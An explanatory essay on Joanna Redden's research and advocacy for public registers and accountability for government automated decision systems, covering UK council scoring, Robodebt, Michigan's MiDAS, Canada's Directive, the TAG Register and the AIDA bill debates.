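# Joanna Redden on public registers and accountability for government algorithms

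## Early searches for hidden government systems, to 2020

Joanna Redden argues that governments should publish lists of the automated systems they use to make or support decisions about people. In her view, a public body should also have to prove that a system is accurate, effective and safe before using it, and should give the people it will affect a say in the choice. Those people should be able to find out about a decision, challenge it and have it corrected if it is wrong. She adds that there are some things governments should not automate at all.

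Redden is a media and information scholar at Western University in Ontario, Canada. She also co-directs the Data Justice Lab, which she founded with Lina Dencik and Arne Hintz at Cardiff University in Wales. The Lab studies how social justice is affected as governments and companies turn more of people's lives into data. Its members call their approach data justice, which means they judge a data system by its effects on inequality and power as well as on privacy and accuracy. Redden explains in *Data justice* that the approach pays particular attention to shifts in power.

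An automated decision system (ADS) is a technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making. It may use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, or apply only a few simple rules. For example, some British councils use a product called Risk Based Verification to estimate the risk of fraud or error in claims for help with rent. Staff then check high-risk claims more thoroughly than low-risk ones. The software does not reject claims, but people whose claims are rated high-risk may have to find more documents and wait longer for the money.

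If the estimate is wrong, the claimant needs contestation, the ability to learn of a decision, see its basis and challenge it. If the mistake did harm, the claimant also needs redress, either correction or compensation. Neither can begin until the claimant knows that the software exists. A request for three more payslips looks like ordinary bureaucracy, and people don't appeal against a score they have never heard of. A public register, a published list of the automated systems that public bodies use with set information about each, would at least let claimants find out that the software exists. They still could not see their own scores in it, so Redden asks for more than a list. In a later opinion article, *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, she argued that, at a minimum, people should be able to find out whether an ADS has used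 their data and should have the resources to fight a wrong assessment.

### First searches in Canada, and a record of harms

Redden came to this position by trying to find out what governments were doing. Her early work concerned "big data" in Canada, the analysis of very large and often combined sets of information. For a book chapter, *Big Data as System of Knowledge* (2015), she interviewed public servants and consultants to investigate how the government was using it. Big data was then the subject of what she called utopian claims about better decisions and lower costs. According to notes on a talk she gave that year, posted on the research blog snurb.info, she worried about secrecy and also about what big data was replacing, because the government had cut other important sources of data so far that officials had little else to compare with the new analysis.

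Redden then made freedom-of-information requests, which use a legal right to ask public bodies for records they hold. She described the work as "counter-mapping", a term from geography for maps that people make themselves because the official map leaves out something that matters to them. Redden tried to map government data systems from the outside because no such map existed.

*Data Harm Record* (Redden, Brand and Terzieva, 2020) kept a running list of harms caused by uses of data systems, drawn from cases reported around the world. Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, widely known as "robo-debt", is the kind of case that makes such a list useful. The government used it to find people it believed had received too much in benefits and to demand the money back, and its errors caused a scandal. Such a list can establish that a type of harm happens and help people recognise it elsewhere.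 It cannot show how often data systems cause harm, because nobody counts the systems that worked, and harms that no journalist, court or campaigner noticed are left out.

### Citizen scoring in Britain

The Lab's largest early search was a one-year project on what its researchers called citizen scoring, the use of data to categorise people, assess them and predict what they will do. For *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018), a team that included Redden and Harry Warne sent 423 freedom-of-information requests to British local authorities and their partner agencies. Twenty were about systems the team had already come across, and the other 403 were general.

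By the end of October 2018, 96 of the 423 requests (23%) had produced some information about data analytics. A reply counted even if it was one line naming a common piece of software. Of the 85 general requests that produced information, ten brought contracts and three brought impact assessments. Authorities answered 173 requests by saying they had no such systems, and 59 by saying they held no information. The researchers did not take these answers as final, because many officials did not recognise the phrase "data analytics" or meant something else by it.

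Other authorities had legal grounds for withholding information. They could refuse requests that would cost more than £450 to answer, equivalent to 18 hours of staff time under the rules, and some pointed out how many departments they would have to consult. Some cited a supplier's commercial interests, in one case on the supplier's advice. Others feared that disclosure would help people commit fraud. Several insisted on a "real name" instead of "Data Justice Lab", though the researchers had enclosed official guidance that allowed them to sign with the lab's name.

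The team also studied six systems closely, interviewing 17 public sector workers who built, managed or used them. One system belonged to Bristol City Council, which combined 35 sets of data on social issues, covering about 54,000 families, with information on matters such as school attendance and domestic abuse. Its analysts then took a group of young people whom services had confirmed as victims of exploitation over the previous two or three years and worked out what they had in common. Software compared every young person in the database with that group and gave each a score from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a closer statistical resemblance to the known victims.

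The model took in only information that might raise risk, so a child's score could rise if they stopped going to school but could not fall because they had a devoted grandmother or a good youth club. Bristol's staff knew this and expected the social worker to supply the missing information. Social workers could not so easily make up for another gap. The comparison group did not include victims whom services had never identified, so children like them might score low.

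Bristol's managers had a reasonable case for the system. Councils were under pressure to join up their records after several notorious deaths in which British agencies had failed to share information, and central government had cut their funding by up to 60% since 2010. Gary Davies, who ran early intervention at the council, also told Sky News, in *The controversial tech used to predict problems before they happen* (2019), that the score was "not making decisions about you or your life". Jen Persson, a privacy campaigner, replied in the same report that people tend to trust the computer, so advice can replace judgement in practice. In the Lab's interviews, a police inspector in Avon and Somerset, where officers used software to rank offenders by risk, complained that some colleagues treated its output as an instruction. This supports Persson's point to some extent, but it is one officer's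 impression, and the researchers did not measure how often staff overruled a score.

Outsiders could check little about the software that the London borough of Hackney was working on with the company Xantura to identify families who might need help. When a member of the public asked for the manuals, the council refused, saying that disclosure would damage Xantura's commercial interests. It also did not tell the families concerned, because it thought this might compromise later interventions. According to promotional material, over 80% of the households the model placed most at risk really were at risk. Even if that is correct, up to one in five of those households were wrongly flagged, and the figure does not show how many families in trouble the model missed. Dencik and her colleagues could not find out what happened to a family with a wrong score, or whether it had any way to object.

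In their journal article *The ‘golden view’*, Dencik, Redden and colleagues (2019) found that none of the six systems gave people a way to see their score, learn how the software had produced it, or question it. This is the best evidence in the early work for Redden's argument, since it comes from interviews and documents about particular systems and does not depend on how many other systems existed.

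The number of systems is much less certain, and people have misquoted it. In March 2023 Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, at a hearing on *Digital exclusion and the cost of living* (2023), that the Lab had found algorithms in use at 53 out of 96 local authorities and about a quarter of police authorities. His figures imply that more than half of councils used algorithms, but 96 was the number of requests that had produced any information. Dencik and colleagues had by then received 328 replies to their 423 requests, and 53 is about 16% of those replies. The police figure came from the civil liberties group Liberty, not the Lab. Liberty lists the forces in *Predictive policing*, and the Lab's article reproduced 14 of them. Two of the 14 had programmes still in development, and most were mapping likely crime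 locations, not scoring individuals. Sky News put 14 forces at almost a third of the national total.

The 53 councils counted as having "predictive analytics" were listed for very different kinds of software. Nineteen were listed for Risk Based Verification, and a few, including Bristol and Hackney, for scoring children or families. Birmingham was listed only for two general-purpose packages for reporting and charting data, and Bournemouth's entries included software for traffic signals. The figure therefore overstates how many councils were scoring people. It also leaves out councils that had a system but did not disclose it, and the Lab's researchers acknowledged in *The scored citizen*, an article for the website Bot Populi, that they had very probably missed some. The count describes 2018 and 2019 and can't be used as an estimate for today.

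Dencik and colleagues concluded from these difficulties that government should keep the list itself. Earlier in 2018, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had asked ministers to publish a list of the algorithms with significant impacts in central government. Dencik and colleagues wanted the list to cover local government and other public services too. A year later the UK government still had not published one, but New Zealand's government had published an overview of the algorithms its agencies were using.

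### Canada's Directive

Canada took a different approach, tying publication to permission to launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before they put an ADS into operation, to publish the results, and to revise them when the system changes. The AIA is an online questionnaire about the system's design, its data, the kind of decision involved and the likely effect on people. Each answer carries points. In the current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure what the department has done to reduce it. A high enough score on the second group lowers the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels.

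| Impact level | Expected impact | Share of maximum score | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | The system alone |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The system alone |
| III | High | 51–75% | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A human must make the final decision |

The level determines the department's other duties, such as how much outside review it must arrange and how much it must tell the public. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a later system, which helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance claims, show a score of 30 points and Level I, the lowest level. At that level, the department did not have to notify claimants or arrange peer review. Claimants could learn of the system from the published assessment, but they had to look for it.

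The Directive covers tools that only support an administrative decision about a client as well as those that make one, according to the Government of Canada's 2025 guide to the AIA, so a system is not exempt just because a person makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's 2021 text excludes national security systems and applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so older systems could continue without an assessment. As a federal rule, the Directive also leaves out provinces, cities and local police. Each department decides whether the Directive applies to its own system and, if it does, fills in the questionnaire itself.

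### Depending on what agencies release

By 2020, Redden and her colleagues had good evidence that British public bodies were scoring people who did not know it and had no way to respond. They had also shown how hard it was to find such systems by asking. They had no reliable total, because their method did not let them distinguish councils that had no system from councils that described theirs in other words. The *FoI Responses working paper* (2021) suggests that this was a real problem. It compares councils' replies with what suppliers and government bodies had published online, and shows that many councils had software capable of prediction that they had not mentioned. Some had called it "data matching", and one social enterprise that runs children's services for several authorities admitted only to "some basic data monitoring".

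The early researchers learned even less about whether the systems did any good. Hackney's developers told the Lab that councils lacked the baseline figures needed to measure the effect of an alert, and other councils said they could not afford a full evaluation. Because there were no such studies to request, even a candid reply would not have settled the question. The researchers could fairly say that the promised benefits were unproven, but not how many families wrong scores had harmed or correct ones had helped. Redden next studied cancelled systems, which agencies are sometimes more willing to discuss.

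## The study of 61 cancelled systems, 2020 to 2022

Redden wrote *Automating Public Services* (2022) with Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and Harry Warne of the Data Justice Lab. Carnegie UK, a foundation concerned with public wellbeing, supported the study. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or abandoned in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and asked why.

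The team did its main research between February and September 2020. It asked academics and civil society groups in different countries for examples, and searched news reports, government documents and websites by keyword for others. It then chose 12 cases for closer study, four each in fraud detection, policing and child welfare, and interviewed 23 people with experience of them, including lawyers, campaigners and officials. The researchers also approached four people about a child welfare system in Illinois, but two declined and two never replied.

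Public bodies stopped 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums. The researchers recorded every reason they could find for each decision, so many cases count more than once. In 31 cases the government doubted that the system was effective. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26, journalists had published critical investigations of 24, and 19 involved legal action.

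Redden's October 2022 essay on the study, *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, called the frequency of disappointing results one of the study's most important findings. Redden and Grant had reported in *Learning from cancelled systems*, while the research was under way, that some systems added to the workload they should have reduced. Hackney's software for identifying families who might need help was one of the disappointments. The council dropped it in 2019, saying that the data were more limited than expected and the benefits had not appeared. A year earlier, press reports had credited the system's alerts with bringing early support to 400 families, so it may have done some good but not enough to justify the cost.

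Like the earlier *Data Harm Record*, these figures can't show how often systems fail, because nobody knew how many systems there were. Redden and her co-authors acknowledged that their list might be incomplete and that they could not identify patterns with certainty while governments kept no registers. They recommended registers for every level of government. Their search of news reports would also turn up systems that journalists had criticised and miss those an agency dropped quietly, so the share of cancellations attributed to media criticism is probably too high.

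Facial recognition accounts for 17 of the 61 cases. Many of these are bans by American cities, and the researchers could not be sure whether the local police had already tried the technology. A ban on technology a city may never have used shows what its council would accept, but not how well the technology worked. Excluding the 18 pre-emptive bans, 31 of the remaining 43 systems (72%) were in use before they were stopped. That share is uncertain, because projects cancelled during development are the hardest for outsiders to find. The individual cases are better evidence than the totals, since they show how a system harmed people and what it took to stop it.

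### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It used a method called income averaging, which the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

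Suppose a woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, A$15,600 in all, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. She should get the full A$500. Averaging spreads her A$15,600 over all 26 fortnights of the year, as if she had earned A$600 in each. That would reduce her benefit by A$300 a fortnight, so over the 13 fortnights of her claim she would appear to owe A$3,900 when she owes nothing.

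Averaging gives the right answer for people with the same pay every fortnight, but not for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, many of whom need benefits for only part of the year.

The department had compared tax records with benefit claims before, but staff investigated each mismatch until 2016, when it automated that step. According to Redden and colleagues, the number of debt notices rose from 20,000 a year to, at one point, 20,000 a week. Recipients had 21 days to correct the discrepancy, and if they failed to explain it, they officially owed the money. The woman in the example would have had to prove which fortnights she had earned her wages in.

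Some people had to look for seven-year-old paperwork. Others first heard of the debt from a debt collector, because the letter had gone to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. People who phoned could spend hours trying to reach an official, then learn that they could not see the information about their own case. Meanwhile, the government could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Beach found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it.

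### Why it lasted, and what followed

Beach quotes a later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, on how officials handled warnings they received before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law, which required the department to consider people's actual earnings in each fortnight. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By March, the draft Cabinet proposal said it needed none. The draft did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

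According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. A tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected averaging in numerous cases, and the national ombudsman published a critical report in 2017. The government carried on until November 2019, when it conceded, in a court case brought by Victoria Legal Aid for Deanna Amato, that her debt of about A$2,500 was unlawful. In 2020 it cancelled every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging.

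The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The new evidence supported a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation. The broadcaster SBS reported that this would go to about 125,000 registered claimants.

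Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their case, or ask to have their losses assessed individually. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Joel Townsend of Victoria Legal Aid told Redden's team that Robodebt was a failure of policy that began before the technology was involved. He has a point, since a clerk with a calculator could have averaged someone's income and reached the same wrong answer. But a clerk who had to investigate each case might have noticed that the person was out of work, and could not have sent 20,000 notices a week.

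### Michigan, and who has to prove what

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Its MiDAS system, launched in 2013, averaged people's earnings over three months and compared the result with their weekly reports. If the two did not match, the system sent a notice to an email account linked to the benefit claim, not to their personal email. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could face a demand for repayment and a penalty of four times the amount. In two years MiDAS falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and the state's auditors put its error rate at 93%. The agency later admitted that no human had reviewed most of the cases. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes.

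Redden and her co-authors argue that in both places the government made people prove their innocence when it should have had to prove the debt. They want agencies to stop using systems that automatically infer guilt and issue charges. An agency that suspects an overpayment should have to prove it, and the person should get information about the case and resources to challenge it. In the earlier example, the department would have needed evidence that the woman was working in the fortnights for which she claimed.

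The authors also say that before an agency introduces a system, it should have to show that the system is safe and effective and publish its reasons for thinking it legal. They compare this to health and safety rules that require suppliers to test a product before people use it. They also want agencies to examine how similar systems have failed elsewhere and explain publicly what they will do differently. An agency introducing a new fraud detection system, for instance, should explain how it will avoid false accusations like those in Australia and Michigan.

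Robodebt is a strong argument for publishing the legal assessment. The government had legal advice and left it out of the Cabinet proposal, so it might have left out another confidential review too. Proof of effectiveness is harder to define, and the study sets no minimum standard. Los Angeles County had an easy decision because its child abuse model had a false-positive rate of 95% when tested on past reports. A system that wrongly flags one family in five would be harder to judge. That error rate might be tolerable if the only consequence were an offer of help, but unacceptable if the family were charged with fraud.

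The alternative to software is usually a human official, who may also be careless or prejudiced. Redden and her colleagues accept this, but reply that people can discuss a decision more easily with a human than with an automated system. They call for more work on how humans and automated systems could best operate together. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the study did not compare error rates. A 2017 law made Michigan return to manual fraud detection, and we can't tell from the study how many mistakes its staff then made. The study does show that taking staff out of the process allowed one faulty calculation to affect tens of thousands of people.

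### The limits of going to court

Victims of these systems sued, often successfully. Of the 19 cases the study lists under legal action, nine were city council bans and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the ten challenges had succeeded when the team finished its count. One concerned SyRI, which combined personal data to identify addresses with a higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

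Redden and her co-authors nevertheless think governments should not leave the job to the courts. They cite the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, who argues that litigation is slow and expensive, does not always compensate people properly or change how agencies work, and may not hold the system's supplier responsible. SyRI had been operating for years before the ruling, after which the Dutch minister responsible said she wanted to develop a new system. In Michigan, a compensation case filed in 2015 was still going when the researchers wrote.

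A court case ended Robodebt after the ombudsman's criticism and the tribunal's decisions had failed to stop it. The evidence therefore supports adding checks before launch but keeping legal challenges, which people will still need when an agency ignores the checks.

### Public involvement and the right to refuse

People may not want a system even if it is legal and accurate. When the study came out, Redden said in Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) that automating public services needed wider public debate. She and her colleagues want agencies to involve the people a system will affect before deciding to use it. Boston's school officials, for example, used an algorithm to plan bus routes, hoping to make pick-up times fairer across the city. They had not asked parents, who protested that the new schedules would disrupt their lives. The officials withdrew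 the plan and began working with parents on new schedules.

The authors want agencies to consult the public to identify no-go areas, meaning uses of automation that people do not want at all. Their main example is police facial recognition, which by their count 13 American cities had banned. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru influenced the debate with research that found the software misidentified women and people of colour much more often than white men. More accurate software might answer that criticism, but it would also make it easier for the police to identify people in a crowd, giving anyone who objects to that more reason to want a ban.

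The city bans show that elected councils can refuse a technology. They are weaker evidence of what most residents wanted, because they followed years of campaigning by civil society groups and the researchers did not survey the public.

The authors call their approach a "politics of care". The phrase is vague, but they say it requires officials to recognise that these systems give a simplified picture of people's lives and make mistakes, to take time to consult those affected, to respond to criticism, and to be willing not to go ahead. In her essay, Redden adds that scoring people distances administrators further from the public they serve.

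The study's best example of a careful trial comes from Baden-Württemberg, Germany, where police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe tested a program called PRECOBS from 2015 to 2019. The program is based on the theory that professional burglars tend to strike again soon and nearby. Three times a day, police loaded data on recent burglaries. If a burglary resembled earlier ones that had been followed by repeats, and happened in an area with a history of repeats, the program predicted another. An operator checked the prediction before sending it to local officers, and the area then counted as high-risk for seven days.

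The police consulted a data protection officer and arranged for the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law to evaluate the project. Its researchers found the program moderately effective in urban areas and ineffective in more rural ones. Officers were about evenly split over it. The trial cost an estimated €500,000, and the state's interior minister ended it because the police could make better use of their resources. The case is good evidence for independent evaluation but a weak test of public involvement, since officials and experts made the decision and civil society groups raised few objections.

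Critics had more influence in New Zealand. In 2012 the government announced plans for a model to estimate a young child's risk of abuse or neglect, so that social workers could offer families help early. Because the model was public, academics could examine it. They objected that it produced too many false alarms and that its most important variables were stand-ins for poverty, so it would cast suspicion on poor families. An ethical review concluded that many of the problems could be reduced, but in 2015 the minister responsible, Anne Tolley, cancelled the project before a planned observational study. Neil Ballantyne, who has researched the case, calls the cancellation a political decision. He notes that more than half of the newly identified cases would have been false positives.

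Redden and her colleagues praise the government for listening to criticism. But the decision also shows that two of their demands can conflict, because an agency can't prove that a model works if it cancels the study that would test it. Thomas Berlin Hovmand, an official in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, faced the same problem. Gladsaxe had proposed a system to identify vulnerable children early, but the government shelved the idea after public criticism and a data leak. Hovmand asked the researchers whether officials didn't also have an ethical obligation to try to help such families. He had wanted a small project with outside review, to give politicians some experience to base a decision on.

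The authors say they do not aim to discourage innovation. They accept that better use of data can improve public services, and they regard a cancellation after a careful pilot as a useful result. They object to systems that affect people's lives without proper testing. Hovmand's small project could meet that standard, unless the public had already declared the scoring of children a no-go area. The authors do not say who would have the right to declare one. Parents whose children might be scored, people who have suffered abuse and taxpayers could all reasonably expect a say, and the authors do not explain whose view should prevail if these groups disagree.

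## The TAG Register and the dispute over Canada's AI bill, 2024

Redden had no official list of government systems to work from, so she set out to compile one for Canada. Her team launched the Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) Register in April 2024 with 303 entries. About 95% of them were tools that federal bodies had used or tried out.

According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024), Redden developed the register with Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann, all researchers at Western University's Starling Centre. They collaborated with the Public Law Project, a British legal charity. For two years they gathered mentions of AI and automated tools from news reports, parliamentary documents and replies to access-to-information requests (Canada's freedom-of-information requests).

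Some of the tools help officials make decisions about people. In 2018 the immigration department began two pilot projects to help officers sort applications for temporary visas, and it later made both permanent. The software can find an applicant eligible. A spokesperson told the Canadian Press that the department's systems can't reject anyone or recommend a rejection (*Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, CTV News). But applicants the software doesn't clear may wait longer for an answer. The Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy uses AI to search insolvency filings for signs that a debtor is breaking the rules, and analysts examine the cases it flags.

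Other entries have little to do with decisions about people. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses machine learning to track invasive plants, insects and molluscs, and the navy tested a voice assistant for relaying commands to ships. The Logic's *Canadian government used AI in over 300 initiatives* reported that the Canada Revenue Agency has used software to gauge the tone of its own internal audit reports.

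The team acknowledged that its sources often did not show when an agency had introduced a tool or why, what data the tool used, whether it had caused problems, or whether the agency still used it. The total of 303 is not a count of systems running in April 2024, because it includes finished experiments, such as a hiring trial that the Department of National Defence ended in March 2021, and leaves out any tool the team's sources did not mention.

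The Canadian Press filled some of these gaps by asking the agencies. The Public Health Agency said it had dropped a project that searched public social media posts for warning signs of suicide, partly because of the cost. Global Affairs Canada did not reply to questions about its experiment with AI-written briefing notes. The Canada Border Services Agency would not give an update on software meant to spot guns and gun parts in X-rays of mail, saying that details of its enforcement work might help people evade it. That is a fair reason for not explaining how the software recognises a gun part, but a weaker one for not saying whether the project still exists, since a document tabled in Parliament in January 2023 had already mentioned it.

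### The argument for registers

In April 2024, Redden and Fenwick McKelvey, who studies technology policy at Concordia University in Montreal, argued for official registers in an opinion article for The Conversation. Their premise was that policymakers can't design effective oversight unless they can see how agencies and businesses already use AI. For example, a member of Parliament who has never heard of the visa software won't ask how often it makes mistakes. The public also needs to know how AI is being used to debate whether, where and how to use it.

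Redden uses the TAG Register as evidence that outsiders can recover only part of this knowledge. After two years of work, her team often still could not tell whether an agency was using a tool. The agencies could easily answer that question, so she wants government to keep the record. The register's blanks make its total less useful, but they support her argument, since one of the register's stated aims was to show how little information was available.

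Redden and McKelvey wanted agencies to explain what they intend each system to do, disclose how they bought it and how the companies involved work, and answer citizens' requests for information. Their article also reports other advocates' proposals that a register include audit results and details of the datasets and variables a system uses. An immigration lawyer reading such an entry for the visa software would learn which facts about an applicant the software considers, and might also learn whether anyone had checked that it clears equally qualified people from different countries at the same rate.

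They think an independent public authority should run the register, with enough money to maintain it. They don't explain why it should be independent, but one possible reason is that, under Canada's existing rules, a department that wants to avoid attention has an incentive to decide that the Directive on Automated Decision-Making does not cover its system. The money would pay for finding out, year after year, which tools an agency has changed or stopped using.

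Redden and McKelvey point out that Amsterdam, Helsinki, New York and Nantes already publish registers, so the idea is practical at least for a city. They also want registers to cover businesses. The TAG Register offers less support for this much larger demand, because the team studied public bodies. A private company could object, with more reason than a government department, that publishing its datasets and variables would help its competitors, and Redden and McKelvey do not answer that objection in the article.

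### 303 tools and 18 assessments

By April 2024 the government had published only 18 of the Algorithmic Impact Assessments that the Directive requires. Redden and McKelvey cited that number as a sign that the Directive had not made government AI as transparent as intended, and press coverage compared it with the 303 tools in the TAG Register.

When the Canadian Press asked about the gap, a spokesperson for the Treasury Board, which is responsible for the Directive, said that the rule applies to AI with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and that many federal uses of AI have no such impact.

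The reply is correct on this narrow point, because the two numbers cover different kinds of system. A program that tracks invasive molluscs counts towards the 303 but needs no assessment. The TAG Register also includes trials that ended long ago and about 15 tools from outside the federal government, where the Directive doesn't apply. It may also include older or national security systems that the Directive exempts.

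But the spokesperson did not say how many of the 303 tools directly affect people, as software that sorts visa applications or flags debtors clearly does. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a closer comparison from the TAG Register, where Redden's team found published government assessments for only 4% of the 303 tools, or about 12. If both counts are right, some of the 18 assessments were probably for systems that the team had not found, which would be another sign that the register was incomplete.

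The 4% figure still counts tools that the Directive doesn't cover, such as those involving molluscs. Checking whether departments obeyed the Directive would require the share of covered tools that had a published assessment. Without that figure, the gap between 303 and 18 isn't evidence that departments broke the rule, but it is good evidence that the published assessments can't serve as a register, since a reader who relied on them would have missed most of the federal government's AI.

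### A bill that left out government

Redden thought the TAG Register also exposed a problem with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government had introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy in the private sector. The act would have created new duties for "high-impact" AI systems, including those used in employment, but it mostly would not have applied to government.

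In its hiring trial, National Defence used one platform to shortlist candidates for interview and another to assess their personality, cognitive ability and social skills. A company that did the same could have faced new legal duties under AIDA, but the department would have had none. The trial may have been fair, since candidates had given explicit consent and the department said that humans made the decisions, but Redden objects that the bill would not have required anyone to check.

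Federal departments already had the Directive, but it is an internal government rule, which ministers can weaken without asking Parliament. Redden and McKelvey added that the European Union's AI Act and the White House's executive order on AI both covered government uses, and that several labour organisations, including the Canadian Labour Congress, wanted AIDA to cover them too.

Their other main complaint was that the government had rushed the bill without meaningful consultation. Ministers disagreed, and in an announcement that April the Prime Minister described extensive engagement with stakeholders. The record mostly supports Redden and McKelvey. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) report in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that the government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it. It later held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27, but only nine were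 with members of civil society, so ministers hardly heard from the people whom AI systems might harm.

The article drew here on a study of Canadian AI policy from 2011 to 2022 that McKelvey had coordinated with Sophie Toupin. McKelvey (2024) summarised the study in *New Report*, writing that governments had treated AI mainly as economic and industrial policy and that national investment in the technology had dampened discussion of its risks. The study also found that policy contained little about Indigenous rights, creative work or the environment.

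Redden and McKelvey concluded that Parliament should split AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27 and send it back for public consultation and redrafting. OpenMedia's *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee* similarly asked members of Parliament to send the act back for full consultation and restart their hearings on it.

### "Vague existential risks"

Redden and McKelvey also criticized the C$2.4 billion AI package that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had just announced. They complained that only 4% of it would go to AI's social impacts. By their account, this share would cover "vague existential risks", help for workers who might lose their jobs, and a "paltry amount" for a commissioner to enforce AIDA.

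The arithmetic is right. The Prime Minister announced C$50 million to retrain workers, C$50 million for a new AI Safety Institute and C$5.1 million for the commissioner's office, which together make up 4.4% of the package. Another C$2 billion was for computing power.

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The phrase in the article seems to refer to the Safety Institute, though the announcement did not use the term. The announcement gave the institute the job of studying the dangers of "advanced or nefarious AI systems" and helping the country guard against them, with some attention to the communities they might affect.

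The word "vague" suggests that Redden and McKelvey were unimpressed by this part of the plan, but they did not argue that advanced AI poses no existential risk or that nobody should study the question. It isn't clear that they wanted the institute to have less money, since they counted its funding as part of a share they considered too small. The phrase also comes from one sentence about a budget, in an article with two authors. Redden's views on safety are much clearer in the study of cancelled systems, which called for agencies to show that a system is safe before using it on the public. Someone could support that demand whatever they believed about the dangers of future AI.

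### Two briefs to the committee

Redden had already raised some of her objections with Parliament. On 24 November 2023, she and six other scholars sent a brief, *Submission to The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on Bill C-27* (Bannerman, Smith and colleagues, 2023), to the House of Commons committee studying the bill. They asked Parliament to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right in the bill, to bring data collection by government institutions and political parties under oversight, and to delay AIDA until the public had been fully consulted.

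They also wanted an "intersectional lens" throughout the bill, meaning attention to how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine. A hiring program might treat women as a group and Black applicants as a group fairly, but often reject qualified Black women. A check on sex alone or race alone would miss the problem. Bannerman and colleagues therefore asked for rules that covered harms to groups, including harms that build up over time. An independent regulator would develop the rules in public proceedings that had to include the people most affected.

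The brief said some of its recommendations matched those in earlier submissions, including one from LEAF, a Canadian organisation that campaigns for women's legal equality. LEAF's *Bill C-27* asked for AIDA to cover government institutions and for companies to publish equity and privacy audits before they use or sell a system.

Eighteen days before Redden and her co-authors sent their brief, the same committee received different advice about timing. In *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, Gillian Hadfield (2023) urged Parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible. Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Toronto and a member of the Canadian AI Advisory Council, agreed that the bill had critical flaws and proposed amendments. But the government expected to take two years after the bill passed to write the detailed regulations, and she thought the technology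 was moving too fast for that. She wanted Parliament to leave most of the detail to regulations because a government can change them more quickly than a law.

Hadfield's approach works best for flaws that regulations can fix. Ministers could use regulations to set stricter tests for a hiring program, for example, but they normally can't use them to extend a law to bodies its text excludes. Redden and McKelvey therefore had a good reason to want the exemption for government removed before Parliament voted.

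Hadfield also wanted a register, but of large AI models. Developers would have to register any model above a certain size and level of capability. She suggested setting the threshold at or slightly above the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model was, how they had trained it and on what data, and what they knew it could do. Using an unregistered model would be illegal. She was concerned about systemic harms, which spread beyond particular victims. For example, trading algorithms might interact in ways that destabilise a financial market, even if each one worked as its owner intended.

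Neither register could replace the other. The simple arithmetic behind Robodebt would have fallen far below Hadfield's threshold, and a list of the tools that government departments use would not reveal that a company was training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Canada could keep both registers. Both briefs criticized AIDA for focusing too much on harm to individuals. Bannerman and her colleagues were worried about groups, and Hadfield about whole markets and institutions.

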